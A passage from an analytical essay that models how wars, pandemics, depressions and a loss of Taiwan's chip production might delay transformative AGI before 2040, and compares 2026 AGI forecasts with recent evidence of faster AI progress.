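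How much the spread of production helps can be roughly calculated. If the supply of AI chips grows by a factor of g each year, and a war removes a share s of it while the rest keeps growing at the same rate, the setback in years is

ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(g)

If supply doubles every year, losing 92% of it causes a delay of 3.6 years, losing 70% causes a delay of 1.7 years, and losing half causes a delay of one year. The 70% figure is McGuire and Ottinger's more recent estimate of Taiwan's share. TSMC has also begun making advanced chips in Arizona. The formula may understate the delay, because factories elsewhere depend partly on TSMC's engineers and might grow more slowly after a war.

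In another way it is too pessimistic. A war would cut off new chips, but those already in data centres would keep working, and most of them are outside Taiwan. AI can also improve without new chips. In the AI Futures Project's model, capabilities grow through better software as well as more computing power.

Still, the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan is the best reason to think that past disasters are a poor guide to the next one. In both world wars, the leading industrial economy, the United States, was out of the enemy's reach. Today a dispute over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is one of the most likely causes of a great-power war. The nearest precedent may be from 1942, when the United States lost almost all of its natural rubber supply. Synthetic rubber had replaced most of it by 1944, but synthetic rubber is much easier to make than advanced chips.

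### Whether AI makes war more likely

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that progress in AI itself raises the risk of war. If an American company were close to building AGI, Russia or China might expect to lose its export markets and military standing, and would have little time to act. An attack could be nuclear, conventional, economic or cyber.

This is plausible, but it requires a government to believe that attacking a nuclear-armed country is less dangerous than falling behind it. Stealing the technology would usually be safer, and a country that can do that has less reason to start a war over it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think China could probably steal the method for training an AI that outperforms human researchers, if an American company built one soon. There is no historical rate for a war of this kind,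 so the size of the effect is a matter of judgement.

Timing also limits the effect, because the motive to attack becomes strong only once AGI looks close. A war risk of 1.8% a year gives a 30% chance of war over 20 years. Doubling the annual risk for just the last five years would raise that chance to 37%, while doubling it throughout would raise it to 52%.

### Steps in time or steps in logic

Ngo's other main objection was about the order of the steps. According to the paper, the technical steps have about a 1% chance of being complete by 2043. If they are complete by then, they will probably have been finished shortly before the deadline, leaving very little time for a disaster afterwards. The chance of derailment should therefore be far below 62%, the paper's combined estimate for war, pandemic, depression, regulation and AI-caused delay.

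Sanders replied that the calculation first estimates the chance that the world would reach transformative AGI if nothing went wrong, and then the chance that something goes wrong along the way. The steps are not a timeline, so a war in 2028 can derail a technology that was due in 2042.

That answers the objection, but Ngo pointed out that the paper does not keep to this reading. Some of its arguments for a higher risk, such as a rival's motive to attack, assume that AGI already exists. Sanders replied that expensive AGI would come well before AGI cheap enough to replace most workers, so the expensive kind could provoke a war that delays the cheap kind. The reply works only if the gap between the two is long.

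If a technology is due in 2042, a delay of a year or two would push it past the deadline, which helps to explain why Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought so many disasters would derail it. When they extend the deadline to 2100, their estimate of the chance that wars, pandemics and depressions prevent transformative AGI in time falls from 40% to 16%. The longer period contains more of these disasters, but there is usually time to recover. They also advise anyone who expects AGI within 5 or 10 years to reduce their derailment estimates substantially.

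### Events that speed AI up

A calculation that includes only delays will be biased if equally extreme events could bring AI forward. Ngo called these "rerailments" and gave three examples: an international race like the space race, an expensive superintelligence that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. With a 5% chance for each, and the paper's own figures for everything else, the calculation becomes:

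1. The chance of being on track if nothing extreme happens is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46, or about 1%.
2. The chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 38%.
3. The chance that at least one event puts the world back on track is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%.
4. The chance of transformative AGI by 2043 is then 0.01 × 0.38 + 0.99 × 0.14, or 14%.

This is more than 30 times the original 0.4%. Even if each event had only a 1% chance, the result would be about 3%. Sanders conceded that they had assigned no explicit probability to such events, that assigning one leads to much higher numbers, and that it was "very reasonable to do so".

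The 14% shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because the 5% figures are illustrative. Ngo also acknowledged that a world that is off track may be decades away from AGI, and a boom is unlikely to make up decades. The model's real contribution is to show that the effect of extreme events depends on where the forecast starts. If q is the chance of AGI by some date when nothing extreme happens, d the chance of derailment and u the chance of a rerailment, then

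chance of AGI by the date = q × (1 − d) + (1 − q) × u

If d is 40%, counting only the three kinds of disaster, and u is 14%, the two effects cancel out when q is 26%. When q is lower, extreme events make AGI by the deadline more likely, because a low probability has more room to rise than to fall, and when q is higher they make it less likely. For example, they reduce an initial estimate of 80% to 51%.

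A single event can also delay AI in some ways and speed it up in others. Another critic gave a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely. The critic thought this would happen mainly if the invasion came before about 2030, leaving time for a government-funded race to make up for the lost chips. The Second World War similarly sped up the development of electronic computers.

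### A disaster has to come first

The paper's 20-year chances of disaster also need adjusting for when AGI arrives. Suppose disasters begin at a rate of 2% a year, and AGI is equally likely to arrive at the end of 2029, the end of 2032, the end of 2036 or after 2039.

| When AGI would arrive | Years in which a disaster could come first | Chance that one does, before 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2029 | 3 | 6% |
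| End of 2032 | 6 | 11% |
| End of 2036 | 10 | 18% |
| After 2039 | 13 | 23% |
| Average | | 15% |

The chance that a disaster comes before both AGI and 2040 is 15%, compared with 23% for a disaster at any time before 2040.

Not all of that 15% is a chance of delaying AGI past 2040. In the last row, AGI misses 2040 with or without a disaster. In the first row, a disaster would have to delay AGI by more than ten years. An early arrival date therefore makes derailment less likely, because it leaves less time for a disaster to happen and means the disaster would have to cause a longer delay.

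### When forecasters now expect AGI

Forecasts from 2026 differ by decades, partly because they define the milestone differently.

| Forecast | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | First general AI system | Median of November 2030 |
| Expert panel, April–May | AI that outperforms strong professionals in all non-physical jobs | 80% before 2100, with a median of 2050 if it happens |
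| Superforecasters on the same panel | The same | 80% before 2100, with a median of 2047 if it happens |

The last two rows are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gives a 25% chance that AGI comes by 2039, assuming it comes before 2100. Multiplying that by the 80% chance that it comes before 2100 gives a 20% chance by 2039.

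These forecasts also treat disasters differently. Lifland and colleagues assume no "substantial deliberate slowdown", which alone doesn't exclude wars, but the condition on the group's August forecasts did. The expert panel and Metaculus forecasts of AGI's arrival had no conditions, so a careful forecaster would have allowed for disasters. At least some people on Metaculus seem to have thought about them, since the site listed a Chinese war over Taiwan as a key factor when its median for a weaker form of general AI was April 2028. It is unclear whether the expert panel did the same. Subtracting the risk of disaster again from an unconditional forecast would count it twice.

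Recent evidence favours the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. The expert panel's short-term forecasts fit this pattern. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model from Anthropic had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

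However, a forecaster who was right about 18 months can still be wrong about 2040, and the forecasts with the earliest dates change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its lead forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months. In August he gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2028 AI would be better than the best human researchers at developing AI. By November the whole group thought this would probably happen in 2027, mostly because of one new report.

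### What has overtaken the 2023 paper

In that report METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this kind of feedback was unlikely before transformative AGI. They pointed out that steam engines, electricity and computers all helped produce more of themselves without causing a sudden take-off. They also argued that AI research was short of money rather than talent, so AI as capable and as expensive as a person would change little. AI has now sped up AI research well before it can do most jobs, so their assumption about feedback no longer holds.

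Their assumption about computing power has not held up well either. They estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second and thought it 80% likely that AGI would need an amount within a factor of 10,000 of that. Mainly for this reason, they gave only a 16% chance that AGI would become cheap enough. Language models that use roughly 500 billion parameters for each token already do skilled work. At 100 tokens a second, a model of that size needs about 10¹⁴ calculations a second, a million times fewer than the lower estimate for the brain.

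They gave AI a 40% chance of learning faster than people, because many human skills depend on years of real-world feedback. One such skill is research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running. The AI Futures Project reports preliminary tests by P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at this skill.

Their doubts about robots have held up better. They gave a 60% chance that cheap, capable robots would follow once the earlier steps were complete. Neither the expert panel nor the AI Futures Project requires AI to do physical work, so AI that could replace plumbers as well as programmers will probably arrive later than their forecasts suggest, which leaves more time for a disaster to delay it.

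### The calculation for 2040

The result of the original calculation depends heavily on the share of disasters assumed to derail AI. Judging by the historical record, about one disaster in ten might halt technological progress. If one in ten also derailed AI, the paper's estimates of the chances of war, pandemic and depression would give about a 7% chance of derailment by 2043 instead of 40%.

For 2040, we can start from the middle estimates of the chance of each disaster, which are 10% for a great-power war, 1.5% for a nuclear catastrophe outside such a war, 3% for a 1918-scale pandemic and 8% for a global depression. The next table uses three assumptions about what those disasters would do to AI:

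- **Historical share.** One disaster of any kind in ten causes a long delay.
- **Chips at risk in a great-power war.** The share rises to 75% for great-power wars, as in the 2023 paper, and stays at one in ten for the rest.
- **Taiwan lost without a great-power war.** There is also a 10% chance that China invades or blockades Taiwan and no other great power fights. This too causes a long delay in 75% of cases. (McGuire's forecasts imply about 12% for such an invasion within ten years.)

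AGI has the same four equally likely arrival dates as before, and a long delay lasts four years.

| Assumption | Disaster with a long delay before 2040 | It also comes before AGI | It pushes AGI past 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical share | 2% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Chips at risk in a great-power war | 9% | 5% | 1.7% |
| Taiwan lost without a great-power war | 16% | 10% | 3% |

The last column is much lower than the others because a four-year delay pushes AGI past 2039 only if it would otherwise have arrived at the end of 2036. An eight-year delay would also push an arrival at the end of 2032 past 2039, raising the 3% to 5%.

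The 75% figure is probably too high for great-power wars in general. A war between the United States and Russia might leave Taiwan's factories untouched, and losing 70% of chip supply would set supply back less than two years if the remaining 30% kept doubling. But the figure could be too low for a nuclear war that destroyed American data centres and research laboratories. The table uses the one-in-ten share for nuclear catastrophes outside great-power wars, most of which would happen far from the leading AI companies.

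The frequency of disasters affects the result less than either the share that delay AI or the expected date of AGI. With the historical share, using the high estimates for the frequency of all four disasters instead of the middle ones raises the result from 0.4% to 0.8%. Keeping the middle estimates and changing only the share for great-power wars, from 10% to 75%, raises it from 0.4% to 1.7%.

The arrival date matters even more. Under the third assumption, the chance of derailment is 12% for someone sure that AGI is due at the end of 2036, but zero for someone sure that it is due at the end of 2029. In the second case, AGI would arrive by the end of 2033 even after a four-year delay.
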